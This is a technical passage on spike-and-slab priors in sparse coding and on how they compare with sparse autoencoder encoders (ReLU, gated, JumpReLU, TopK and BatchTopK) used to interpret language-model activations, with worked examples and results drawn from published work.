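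Suppose that K of n atoms are present, each atom has length 1 and the noise has standard deviation 1. Under conditions on the dictionary, nearly all of the posterior probability eventually lies within a constant times √(K log n) of the true code, a property called posterior contraction. The probability of any support that contains all the true features plus extra ones also tends to 0, however weak the true features are. The posterior can still miss weak features, and the theorem guarantees inclusion only for those whose magnitude exceeds a constant times √(K log n). If every present feature exceeds this threshold, the probability of the true support tends to 1, and the magnitudes have the same posterior as if the support had been known in advance.

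The main condition on the dictionary is compatibility. For a support S, the compatibility number is the smallest value of

√|S| × ‖Dv‖ / Σ_S|vᵢ|

over all vectors v whose entries outside S add up, in absolute value, to at most seven times those inside S. It must stay away from zero. If it is zero, the code can change along some v without changing the activation at all. The three atoms from the first section fail for every support, because v = (0.6, 0.8, −1) gives Dv = 0 and passes the seven-times test whichever features are in S. The theorem therefore promises nothing there, even though the smallest L0 did find the right code in one example. There is also a condition on small groups of atoms, which must not come close to cancelling one another.

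The required magnitudes can be large. With 50 features present out of a million, √(K log n) is about 26 noise standard deviations, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If the atoms are close enough to perpendicular, the requirement falls to a multiple of √(log n), which is about 3.7. But the proof then requires every pair of atoms to have a cosine below 1/(8K), or 0.0025. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a language model's dictionary would not meet this condition. These are sufficient conditions, and real performance may be better than they guarantee.

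### Overlapping atoms and the cost of an exact answer

When the atoms are orthogonal, the formula for one observation applies to each coefficient separately. Banerjee and colleagues report that software can do this for 100 million coefficients. Overlap between atoms makes the problem computationally demanding, because the evidence for one feature then depends on which others are present.

We use the same three atoms, with d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and an activation of length 5 that points exactly halfway between d₂ and d₃. We keep w = 0.01, noise of standard deviation 1 and a slab of standard deviation 3. There are only eight possible supports, so we can compute the posterior probability of each. Feature 2 alone has a probability of 0.487, as does feature 3 alone. Both together have only 0.012, so the posterior has two separate peaks.

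Inclusion probabilities can also mislead in this case. Summing the probabilities of the supports that contain each feature gives 0.503 for feature 2 and 0.502 for feature 3. A common rule keeps every feature whose inclusion probability is at least one half, and Ishwaran and Rao cite a result by Barbieri and Berger (2004) that this often gives the best predictions. Here the rule would keep both features, a combination that is almost certainly wrong. One needs the joint probabilities to see that the features are alternatives.

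With K candidate atoms there are 2^K possible supports. George and McCulloch found that checking all of them is feasible up to about 25 predictors. A dictionary of 16,000 atoms has 2^16,000 supports, a number with more than 4,800 digits. The search would also have to be repeated for every activation.

The usual alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which visits each support about as often as its posterior probability warrants. The simplest version, the Gibbs sampler, updates one group of unknowns at a time. With a point-mass spike it gets stuck, because a coefficient of exactly zero forces its switch off, and a switch that is off forces the coefficient to zero. Updating each switch together with its coefficient solves that problem, as Geweke showed in 1996, but a sampler can still spend a long time at one peak of the posterior before it finds another. In 2015 Castillo and colleagues put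 the practical limit for such methods at hundreds or thousands of predictors. Even a long run may not identify one best support. Ishwaran and Rao, who worked on gene-expression data with about 60,000 predictors, note that in such problems often no single support stands out.

### The shape of the slab

The slab's width affects both the estimated magnitude and the inclusion probability. A normal slab with standard deviation 3 shrinks the magnitude by 10%, so an observation of 20 becomes 18, which is off by two noise standard deviations. Widening the slab to 30 nearly removes the shrinkage, but it also lowers the inclusion probability at y = 4 from 0.81 to 0.50. A slab of 300 lowers it to 0.09, because a slab that wide spreads its probability over enormous values and leaves little near 4. Choosing a very wide slab to be neutral about magnitude can therefore strongly affect the inference about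 presence.

Slabs with heavier tails avoid much of this trade-off. A standard Cauchy slab, whose density falls as 1/z², gives an inclusion probability of about 0.63 at y = 4 and shrinks an observation of 20 by only about 0.1.

The slab's tails also matter when the analyst estimates w from the data. Castillo and Mismer (2018), in *Empirical Bayes analysis of spike and slab posterior distributions*, proved that a Laplace slab then leaves the posterior too spread out for some sparse vectors, even though the posterior median is as accurate as possible up to a constant. A Cauchy slab does not have this problem. The difference between the Laplace slab's error and the best achievable error grows slowly. If one coefficient in a million is nonzero, the squared error per nonzero coefficient is at least of order e^√(log 1,000,000), or 41, with the Laplace slab, while the best achievable is about 28.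 Because the lower bound includes an unspecified constant, the theorem alone doesn't establish whether the difference would be noticeable at that scale.

### Two compromises: the spike-and-slab lasso and the horseshoe

Veronika Ročková and Edward George's spike-and-slab lasso uses a Laplace distribution for each part, a narrow one with a large rate λ₀ for the spike and a wide one with a small rate λ₁ for the slab. If λ₀ = λ₁, this is the ordinary lasso, and as λ₀ grows without limit it approaches the point-mass prior. Bai, Ročková and George (2021), in *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO*, show how the penalty adapts to each coefficient. Given its value z, the probability that it came from the slab is

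p*(z) = 1 / {1 + [(1 − w)/w] × (λ₀/λ₁) × exp[−|z|(λ₀ − λ₁)]}

and the penalty rate at z is λ₁p*(z) + λ₀[1 − p*(z)]. With λ₀ = 20, λ₁ = 1 and w = 0.01:

| Size of z | Probability of the slab | Penalty rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 19.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 10.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Small coefficients get almost the full spike penalty and large ones avoid it, whereas the lasso penalises all coefficients at the same rate. The mode still contains exact zeros, and an optimiser can search for it without visiting all 2^K supports. But the objective is no longer convex, so the optimiser may stop at a local peak. The probabilities in the table are also calculated as if z were known. At y = 4 in the earlier example, z itself was uncertain, and a single mode doesn't show that uncertainty.

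The horseshoe prior, which Carvalho and colleagues introduced, has no switch for whether a coefficient is present. Each coefficient is normal with mean 0 and its own standard deviation, drawn from a half-Cauchy distribution (the positive half of a Cauchy) whose scale τ all coefficients share. The resulting density is infinite at zero and has Cauchy-like tails, so the prior pulls small observations strongly towards zero and leaves large ones nearly unchanged. When τ and the noise standard deviation are both 1, the fraction by which the prior shrinks an observation has a U-shaped distribution with most of its weight near 0 and 1, hence the prior's name.

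Continuous priors such as the horseshoe make sampling easier because they have no discrete switches. Banerjee and colleagues report that the whole horseshoe posterior contracts at the rate √(K log n) when each coefficient has one noisy observation. The Laplace prior is also continuous, but its posterior fails in this setting. A continuous prior can therefore work if its peak is sharp enough and its tails are heavy enough. But no coefficient is exactly zero under the horseshoe, so the analyst has to add a threshold to decide which features are present.

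### What a single code leaves out

An SAE's encoder outputs one number per latent. *Variational inference*, a family of methods for approximating posteriors, often trains an encoder too, but that encoder outputs a distribution over the hidden variables. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) draws this contrast and describes an SAE's output as a coefficient vector, not a posterior. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, define a generative model's concept extractor as the posterior distribution of the concepts given the activation. This posterior is a single point if the activation determines the concepts exactly, but generally not when there is noise.

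A latent value of 0.42 could therefore mean a feature that is certainly present but weak, or one that has a 15% chance of being present with a value of 2.7. The code doesn't distinguish these cases, though they call for different conclusions about the text. The lost information also adds up over many tokens. If 1,000 tokens each give y = 3 for some feature, then under the model above about 155 of them should contain it, while a cutoff at an inclusion probability of one half counts none. When two atoms are equally likely to explain an activation, a single code can include one with no sign that the other was just as likely.

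Thresholding the latent's value doesn't recover the missing probability. *Sparsity by Default* (2026) describes a similar problem in Gaussian-process regression, a flexible way of fitting curves, where the standard method gives each input a single relevance score. Dance and Paige (2022) built a spike-and-slab version because thresholding those scores is unreliable when there are many inputs.

Some SAEs do output distributions. The models in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combine a variational autoencoder with a Top-K rule, which keeps only the k largest latents. But a distribution around a latent's value represents uncertainty about its magnitude, not the probability that the feature is present. That inclusion probability depends on the prior presence rate. At y = 4, with the same slab as before, it is 0.30 if the feature is present in 1 of every 1,000 tokens and 0.98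 if it is present in 1 of every 10.

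## Learning a dictionary under a spike-and-slab prior

In a regression, the analyst knows the predictors and infers one list of coefficients. In dictionary learning, each activation has its own code, and the analyst must also infer the dictionary that all the codes share. The prior also needs a presence rate wᵢ for each feature, and a mean μᵢ and standard deviation τᵢ for the feature's magnitude. One activation gives little information about these parameters, but a large collection can determine them.

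The usual fitting method is expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step holds the dictionary and the prior fixed and computes the posterior over each activation's code. The M-step holds those posteriors fixed and updates the rest. Sheikh, Shelton and Lücke (2012), in *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, derive the M-step in closed form:

wᵢ = average of P(sᵢ = 1 | x) over the activations

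μᵢ = Σ⟨zᵢ⟩ / Σ P(sᵢ = 1 | x)

D = [Σ x⟨z⟩ᵀ] [Σ⟨zzᵀ⟩]⁻¹

The sums run over activations, and the angle brackets are posterior averages. The last line is ordinary least squares with posterior averages in place of the unknown codes, so an uncertain feature affects its atom in proportion to the probability that it is present. The rate wᵢ also includes uncertain cases that a cutoff would discard.

The M-step takes little compute, but an exact E-step has to sum over all 2ⁿ supports for every activation, so practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate the E-step.

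### Spike-and-slab sparse coding

*Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio, 2012) uses the working model x = Dz + ε, with a normal slab for each magnitude, to learn image features. Every atom dᵢ has length 1. The rate wᵢ controls presence, while μᵢ and τᵢ control magnitude. An L1 penalty controls both with the single parameter λ, and Goodfellow and colleagues see little reason to tie presence to magnitude in this way.

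The E-step approximates the posterior by treating the features as independent given x, but it keeps the dependence between each feature's switch and its magnitude. If it treated those two as independent as well, a feature whose switch probability had reached zero could never update its magnitude again.

Each feature's update depends on what the other features leave unexplained:

rᵢ = dᵢ · (x − Σ pⱼm̂ⱼdⱼ), summing over j ≠ i

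where pⱼ is the current inclusion probability of feature j and m̂ⱼ its estimated magnitude if present. With a slab centred at zero and noise of standard deviation 1, the new inclusion probability follows from the formula for one noisy observation, with rᵢ in place of y.

The earlier activation of length 5 lies halfway between d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), so both atoms start with a score of 4.74. If we update feature 2 first, again with w = 0.01 and τ = 3, its inclusion probability rises to 0.99 and its magnitude to 4.27. That explains most of the activation, so the score of feature 3 falls to 1.37 and its inclusion probability to 0.007. This effect is called explaining away. It does not occur in restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of feature learner, in which similar atoms have similar activations.

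The approximation captures the competition between features 2 and 3 but understates the uncertainty about which is present. The exact posterior gives each feature a probability of about 0.50, while the approximation gives feature 2 a probability of 0.99. If we had updated feature 3 first, it would have received the 0.99 instead.

Updating one feature at a time was too slow for large dictionaries, so Goodfellow and colleagues update all features at once on a GPU. In the example, both features would then jump to 0.99, and each would remove most of the other's score at the next step. To stop such swings, the method moves only part of the way to each new value. It also limits how far a magnitude can move when its sign flips, because features that inhibit each other could otherwise grow without bound. The method typically runs about 20 rounds of updates.

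### How it compared with ordinary sparse coding

Goodfellow and colleagues learned 1,600 atoms from 6 × 6 image patches and trained a linear classifier using only the atoms' inclusion probabilities as features. These probabilities estimate which atoms are present but not how strong they are.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 labelled training images in ten classes, the spike-and-slab model reached 78.3% accuracy, about the same as sparse coding's 78.8% (each with a margin of 0.9 points). A simpler method that thresholds linear features reached 81.5%. The comparison slightly favours the spike-and-slab model, which averaged its features over a 3 × 3 grid of image regions, while sparse coding used 2 × 2. *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery* (2012), an earlier account of the work, reports 76.2% for the model with a 2 × 2 grid. But sparse coding splits each coefficient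 into a positive and a negative part, so the 3 × 3 grid brought the feature counts closer together (14,400 for the spike-and-slab model and 12,800 for sparse coding).

The spike-and-slab features helped more when labels were scarce. They beat sparse coding and thresholding over a wide range of smaller training sets drawn from CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many examples per class, they reached 51.3% accuracy in cross-validation, while sparse coding reached 48.7% and thresholding 49.1% at best. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a single group of settings for their own method and several for the others, which makes the gain more convincing. They also won a 2011 competition with 48.6% accuracy, using only 120 labelled examples of the test classes. These results don't show whether the learned atoms were the true ones, since a wrong dictionary can still be useful to a classifier.

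### Keeping several candidate supports

Sheikh and colleagues keep the exact formula but sum over far fewer supports. For a fixed support, a normal slab and normal noise give the posterior of the magnitudes in closed form, so only the choice of support needs an approximation. Their method has three steps for each activation:

1. Score every atom by how well it would explain the activation alone.
2. Keep the best few atoms as candidates.
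3. Compute the exact probability of every support made from those candidates, up to a maximum size, plus every support with a single atom, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

With 400 atoms, 10 candidates and at most 8 present, the method considers 1,403 supports instead of 2⁴⁰⁰. In the example of the two overlapping atoms, features 2 and 3 are the obvious candidates. The method then covers 99.2% of the posterior probability and gives each feature the correct inclusion probability of 0.50. Sheikh and colleagues found that it covered more than 99% of the posterior probability on synthetic images made of 10 or 12 possible bars, with two present on average.

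A poor approximation to the posterior also distorts the dictionary. Approximate EM maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and the gap grows as the approximation gets worse. For the activation halfway between d₂ and d₃, the gap is about 0.7 if we treat the features as independent and 0.008 if we use the short list of supports. Orthogonal atoms have no gap under independence, because their exact posterior splits into separate features. Training can therefore improve the bound by making the atoms more orthogonal, even when the true ones overlap. This bias matters for language models, where superposition would make the atoms overlap.

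Sheikh and colleagues tested for the bias by comparing their method with a 2011 method by Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla that assumes independence. They mixed recorded signals using known atoms and made the atoms less and less orthogonal. On noisy speech, the 2011 method got worse as the atoms became less orthogonal, while theirs got better. On brain recordings without added noise, the two methods performed equally well.

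They also compared both methods with two L1 programs, SPAMS and ESCA. The scores below are for 500 data points and measure the error in the recovered directions, with 0 meaning perfect recovery.

| Signals | Candidate supports | Independent features | SPAMS (L1) | ESCA (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10halo | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Sergio7 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Speech4 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
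| c5signals | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

This favours the spike-and-slab prior over L1, but in an easy setting. The true atoms were orthogonal, and there were at most ten of them and never more than the number of dimensions. The sums were small enough to compute exactly, so the first column shows how well the prior can do without truncation. With 200 data points, the independent method did better on two of the four.

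Image denoising is a harder test, with 256 atoms for patches of 64 pixels. At the highest noise level, the candidate method scored 28.35 decibels and the independent method 28.08 (higher is better). At the lowest, the candidate method scored 33.78 and the independent method 34.29. With 400 atoms, the candidate method improved to 28.48 at the highest noise level, while the independent method did not improve with a larger dictionary. However, the independent method was better when computing time was short.

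### Sampling against an L1 penalty

L1 optimisation returns one code, while a Bayesian method averages over many, so a difference in their results could come from the averaging rather than the prior. In *Bayesian and L1 Approaches for Sparse Unsupervised Learning*, Mohamed, Heller and Ghahramani (2012) compared L1 optimisation with Bayesian sampling under a Laplace prior and under a spike-and-slab prior. In each of 20 trials, they hid a random 10% of the entries in each data set and measured how well each method predicted them.

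On 12 × 12 patches of natural images, the three methods did about equally well with few atoms. With 192 atoms for 144 pixels, both Bayesian methods beat L1, and the spike-and-slab prior did best by a wide margin. This suggests that averaging over the posterior helped and that the spike-and-slab prior helped further. The Laplace version's weakness is unsurprising, because a theorem by Castillo and colleagues shows that its posterior stays too far from the true coefficients when they are sparse.

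The sampler draws whether a feature is present, averaging over all possible magnitudes, before it draws the magnitude itself. It is slow, but tuning an L1 penalty also takes time. When Mohamed and colleagues limited the sampler to the time L1 needed, including tuning, it still predicted better than L1. They ran these timed comparisons on small data sets, such as counts of 200 words in 100 documents, and expected sampling to have trouble with large ones.

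### Encoders that output a probability of presence

All the methods so far run a new calculation for every activation. A variational autoencoder (VAE) instead trains an encoder to output the posterior in one pass, but this introduces an amortisation gap. In 2019, Tonolini and colleagues combined the VAE with a spike-and-slab prior in a method called Variational Sparse Coding. As *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (2025) describes it, the encoder outputs three numbers for each latent: a mean μ, a standard deviation σ, and a probability p that the latent is active.

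Training minimises the reconstruction error plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. With a slab of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the divergence for one latent is

p × ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) + p log(p/w) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − w)]

If w = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 for a latent that is certainly off and 8.4 for one that is certainly on with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1. Of that 8.4, 4.6 is for being present at all and 3.8 is for having that particular magnitude. An L1 penalty has no separate term for presence.

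According to *Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision* (2020), the original method uses the encoder's output for learned artificial inputs as its prior, rather than a fixed prior like this one. An extra penalty keeps the average activity of these outputs near a chosen rate. A more recent version, *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), sets one fixed presence rate for all latents.

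Variational Sparse Coding has a promising design, but the evidence for it is limited. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) points out that Tonolini and colleagues did not report a numerical measure of sparsity that accounts for differences in scale between latents. The encoder also gives each latent its own p, which reintroduces the independence assumption. If it outputs 0.5 for each of two competing features, a quarter of its samples contain both and a quarter contain neither, even though exactly one is almost certainly present in the example above.

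Such an encoder is hard to train because a switch that is either on or off provides no gradient. A common workaround replaces the switch with a smooth approximation during training. *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding* (Fallah and Rozell, 2022) instead draws a sample from a continuous distribution and applies a learned threshold, so small samples become exactly zero. With a linear decoder, which is the same as a dictionary, this method beat other sparse distributions in performance and gradient quality. However, it brings back some of Tobit's restriction, because the same sample determines both whether a latent is on and how large it is.

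### Failures of the Gaussian prior

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, the best-known attempt to use variational training on a language model's SAE, used a standard normal prior for every latent, with no spike. With the encoder's variance fixed at 1, the KL divergence reduces to ½Σμᵢ², an L2 penalty. The slope of this penalty is zero at μᵢ = 0, so it shrinks large values strongly but barely affects small ones and doesn't produce exact zeros. Getting sparse codes therefore required adding a Top-K rule.

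The experiments used Pythia-70M, a small language model. The variational SAE ended up with far fewer live latents than an ordinary Top-K SAE. The reported explanation is that the penalty also applies to latents that Top-K has switched off. In the fixed-variance version, training did not actually sample, so this version was a Top-K SAE with an L2 penalty. With sampling on, the share of variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.329.

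Adding noise to every latent is harmful because it can make a Top-K rule select absent features over present ones. As a rough calculation, if all 2,048 latents are absent and each gets noise of standard deviation 1, about 64 of them will exceed 1.86 by chance. A present feature with magnitude 1 and the same noise would exceed 1.86 only about 20% of the time, so a Top-K rule with k = 64 would usually drop it. A spike-and-slab encoder adds no noise to a latent that is off.

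*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2025) describes a related problem in ordinary VAEs with a linear decoder. An unused latent matches the standard normal prior best when it carries pure noise with σ = 1. This noise adds σ²‖d‖²/η to the loss, where d is the latent's atom and η is the decoder's noise variance. As training drives η towards zero, this term becomes huge unless the atom shrinks to zero, which turns the latent off for every input. The VAE can therefore select latents only for the whole data set, not separately for each activation.

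The proposed remedy, VAEase, multiplies each latent by 1 − σ before decoding. A latent with σ = 1 then contributes exactly zero, while one with σ near 0 passes through almost unchanged. The noise that reaches the decoder has variance σ²(1 − σ)², which is zero when σ is 0 or 1, so atoms can keep their length. σ acts as a switch, but it isn't a probability of presence, and the prior has no presence rate to set or learn.

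On synthetic data from three four-dimensional subspaces, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents. The ordinary VAE used the same 13 for all three, and an L1-trained SAE used 10, 11 and 8. Lu and colleagues also tried activations from a Pythia language model:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |
| Top-K SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| L1 SAE | 46.2 | 38.2 |
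| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |

These are good results, but the dictionary had 300 atoms for 512 dimensions, so the test did not cover overlapping features that outnumber the dimensions. Lu and colleagues also did not check whether the latents were interpretable.

The dead latents, the damage from sampling and the fixed set of active latents are therefore evidence against a Gaussian prior, not against a spike-and-slab prior, which allows a latent to be exactly zero on one activation and active on the next. The CIFAR-10 result does count against the spike-and-slab prior, because its extra flexibility brought no gain over sparse coding when labels were plentiful. The bias towards orthogonal atoms and the slowness of sampling are problems of inference, but they are still serious objections to using the prior, because anyone who adopts it has to choose some approximation.

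### The distance to a language model

Neither of the two experiments on Pythia tested a spike-and-slab prior, which *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* lists as an option to try. Dictionary size alone is not the obstacle, since in 2012 Goodfellow and colleagues used this prior to train more than 8,000 atoms on whole images with over 3,000 dimensions. They found that computing the features took roughly as long as in sparse coding.

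The number of features present at a time is a bigger problem for the candidate method. The method works well when a handful of atoms explain each input, but the Top-K SAEs in the Pythia-70M study kept between 64 and 512 latents. Allowing up to 64 present features among 100 candidates would require summing over about 10³⁰ supports for every token. An encoder in the style of Variational Sparse Coding avoids that sum and would need only three outputs per latent, but it would have to treat overlapping features as independent.

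## Choosing an encoder that does not shrink magnitudes

Since 2024, researchers have mostly kept the one-pass SAE encoder, which outputs a single number per latent, but changed how it turns a score into a zero or a magnitude and what the training loss penalises. They first tried to reduce shrinkage.

### How an L1 penalty shrinks a magnitude

Take one atom of length 1 and an activation that is exactly y times that atom. The code is a single number z, which can't be negative, and the basic SAE loss becomes

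(y − z)² + λz

Its slope with respect to z is −2(y − z) + λ. Setting the slope to zero gives

z = y − λ/2

or z = 0 if y is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true magnitude of 1.0 becomes 0.8. There is no noise in this example and the atom is correct, so the whole error comes from the penalty.

If the penalty is instead a fixed λ for any nonzero z, it doesn't depend on how large z is, so the best nonzero z is y itself, with a total loss of λ. Leaving the latent off gives a loss of y². The latent should therefore be on when y is above √λ, which is about 0.63 here, and a true value of 1.0 stays at 1.0.

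| True magnitude | Code with L1 penalty | Code with count penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The count penalty removes the feature with magnitude 0.5 only because the same λ gives this penalty a higher threshold. With λ = 0.04, the count penalty's threshold is also 0.2, and the feature keeps its magnitude of 0.5.

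These two rules are the soft and hard thresholding long used in signal processing. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) connects them to SAEs through a standard iterative method for sparse coding. It takes the method's first step from a code of all zeros and replaces the dictionary in that step with learned weights, which gives a one-pass encoder whose activation function depends on the penalty. An L1 penalty gives a ReLU with λ subtracted from its input, a count penalty gives a hard threshold, and a fixed limit on the count gives a Top-K rule.

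Overlap between atoms changes the amount of shrinkage. For example, the atoms d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.8. With λ = 0.4, either feature's magnitude shrinks by 0.2 when it is present alone. When both are present and both latents are on, each magnitude shrinks by 0.2/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.11. No fixed correction for each latent can undo this exactly, because the shrinkage depends on which other features are present.

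Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage as the divisor that best fits an SAE's reconstructions to the activations. A value of 1 means no bias. For L1-trained SAEs on the attention outputs of layer 6 in Gemma-7B, it was 0.85 with 55 latents active on average, 0.78 with 26 and 0.72 with 15. A stronger penalty shrank the reconstructions more, as the formula predicts. The measure was erratic at some other sites, with several values above 1 and one as high as 2.18.

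### ReLU: one score for both questions

The basic encoder computes both presence and magnitude from one score per latent, w·x + b. The ReLU passes gradients through unchanged when the latent is on, but it is flat when the latent is off, so no gradient reaches the latent's weights.

Like an L1-trained SAE, the Tobit model uses one index for both presence and magnitude. But Tobit includes a noise term, and its likelihood accounts for the values that fall below zero. The SAE has no such correction. It subtracts λ/2 from a magnitude, and it may also need a negative offset to keep out interference from overlapping atoms, which lowers the magnitude further.

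### The gated encoder

Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that sparsity requires the L1 penalty only for detecting features. For estimating magnitudes, the penalty is just a source of bias. Their gated SAE therefore has two formulas for each latent:

on if g·x + a > 0

magnitude = ReLU(w·x + b)

A gated encoder looks like Cragg's hurdle model, with one set of weights for presence and another for the amount. It is harder to train because the data for a hurdle regression include which outcomes are zero, while activations have no labels for which features are present. The gate is also a step function, flat on both sides of its threshold, so the reconstruction error gives it no gradient.

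The training loss gets around this with three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(gate score) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The last term treats the positive gate scores as magnitudes and reconstructs the activation from them through a frozen copy of the decoder. Together, the last two terms are the ordinary L1 loss. The gate is therefore an ordinary L1-trained encoder, but its shrunken values only determine which latents are active. In the example with one atom and λ = 0.4, the best gate score is y − 0.2, so the latent turns on when y exceeds 0.2, and its magnitude can then be the full y. The second reconstruction increases the compute per training update by 50%.

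To save parameters, the standard version ties the two sets of weights by setting w = cg, where c is a positive number learned for each latent. This removes most of the difference from a single-score encoder. Let u = w·x + b be the magnitude score. Then g·x = (u − b)/c, and the gate is on exactly when

u > b − ca

In a tied gated SAE, the gate and the magnitude part share a direction but have separate scales and offsets, so the gate amounts to a threshold on the magnitude score. Tobit constrains the two sets of weights in Cragg's hurdle model more tightly, because it doesn't let the scale and offset vary separately. The tied gated SAE is therefore closer to a Tobit model with an adjustable cutoff than to a full hurdle model.

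### JumpReLU: training the threshold directly

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses the thresholded form from the start. A JumpReLU outputs the score u if u exceeds a threshold θ, and zero otherwise. Each latent has its own θ. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times L0.

The difficulty is how to learn θ. On any single activation, a tiny change in the threshold almost always changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many activations does change smoothly, because raising θ turns the latent off for those activations whose scores were just above it. The slope of the average loss is

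(extra error from turning off a latent with score θ − λ) × p(θ)

where p(θ) is the density of scores at the threshold. In the one-atom example the extra error is θ², so the slope is zero at θ = √λ, which is the hard threshold derived above.

Training estimates this slope from the scores in a narrow window around θ. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few scores fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide. A width of 0.001 worked well across models and layers once the activations were on a common scale.

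The count penalty sends a gradient only to the thresholds. The encoder weights and the dictionary learn from the reconstruction error alone, so no penalty shrinks the magnitudes. In the tied gated SAE, by contrast, the L1 penalty still acts on the direction that the gate and the magnitude share. The two encoders can compute the same functions but receive different training signals. Latents that are always off still need a separate fix, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes a later recipe that adds a small penalty whenever such a latent's score is below its threshold.

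### TopK and BatchTopK: presence by rank

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replace the sparsity penalty with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest scores for each token. Gradients pass only through the latents the encoder keeps, and an auxiliary loss trains inactive latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

With TopK, a latent's presence depends on the other latents. A score of 1.0 counts as present if fewer than k scores are higher and as absent otherwise, so a zero may only mean that k other features were stronger. In the regression models for zeros, by contrast, the probability that an observation is zero depends on that observation's own covariates.

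BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), applies the limit on active latents across a batch of tokens instead of to each token. Suppose k = 2 and two tokens have the scores (3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). TopK keeps 3.0 and 2.5 for the first token, and 1.0 and 0.3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest scores overall, which are 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 for the first token and 1.0 for the second. In practice, the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others.

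After training, BatchTopK switches to a JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents. The threshold is the smallest surviving score in a batch, averaged over many batches. As Barez and colleagues explain, a token's code then no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes how TopK and BatchTopK differ in terms of an equivalent penalty with weight λ. TopK has a separate λ for each token, chosen so that exactly k latents survive, whereas all tokens in a BatchTopK batch share one λ.

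| Encoder | Latent is on if | Magnitude | What trains the selection | Nearest regression model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | score > 0 | score, shrunk by the penalty | ordinary gradient while on | Tobit |
| Gated, separate weights | gate score > 0 | second score | L1 loss on the gate scores | Hurdle |
| Gated, tied weights | score > θ | score | L1 loss on the gate scores | Tobit with a free cutoff |
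| JumpReLU | score > θ | score | estimated slope near θ | Tobit with a free cutoff |
| TopK | score is among the k largest for the token | score | reconstruction error of the chosen latents | none |
| BatchTopK | score is among the largest in the batch | score | reconstruction error of the chosen latents | Tobit with a free cutoff, after training |

### What one direction cannot represent

A threshold partly fixes the problem in the earlier example, which had three atoms, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with one feature present at a time and magnitudes up to 2. With encoder weights d₃, a ReLU needed an offset of −1.6 to keep latent 3 at zero when feature 2 had magnitude 2. That offset reduced latent 3's output from 2 to 0.4 when feature 3 had magnitude 2. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.6 outputs the full 2. But when feature 3 has magnitude 1, the latent's input is 1, which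 is below the threshold, so the output is still 0.

A separate linear gate wouldn't solve this problem. Every activation with feature 3 at a magnitude below about 1.43 lies inside the triangle with corners 0, 2d₁ and 2d₂. If a linear gate is off at all three corners, it is off everywhere inside the triangle. A more flexible gate or a search that compares explanations could do better.

There are other cases in which a linear gate with its own direction would help. Suppose that features 1 and 2 can occur together, feature 1 has a magnitude of at most 0.6, and feature 2 has a magnitude between 1 and 2. Feature 3 occurs only alone, at up to 2. To read feature 2's magnitude correctly whatever feature 1 does, the weights must give d₁ a score of 0 and d₂ a score of 1, so they must be (0, 1). To detect feature 2, a gate can use the weights (−4/3, 1):

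| Features present | Activation | Magnitude score, weights (0, 1) | Gate score, weights (−4/3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at 1.0 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 at 0.6 and 2 at 1.0 | (0.6, 1) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 at 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 at 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.6 | 0 |

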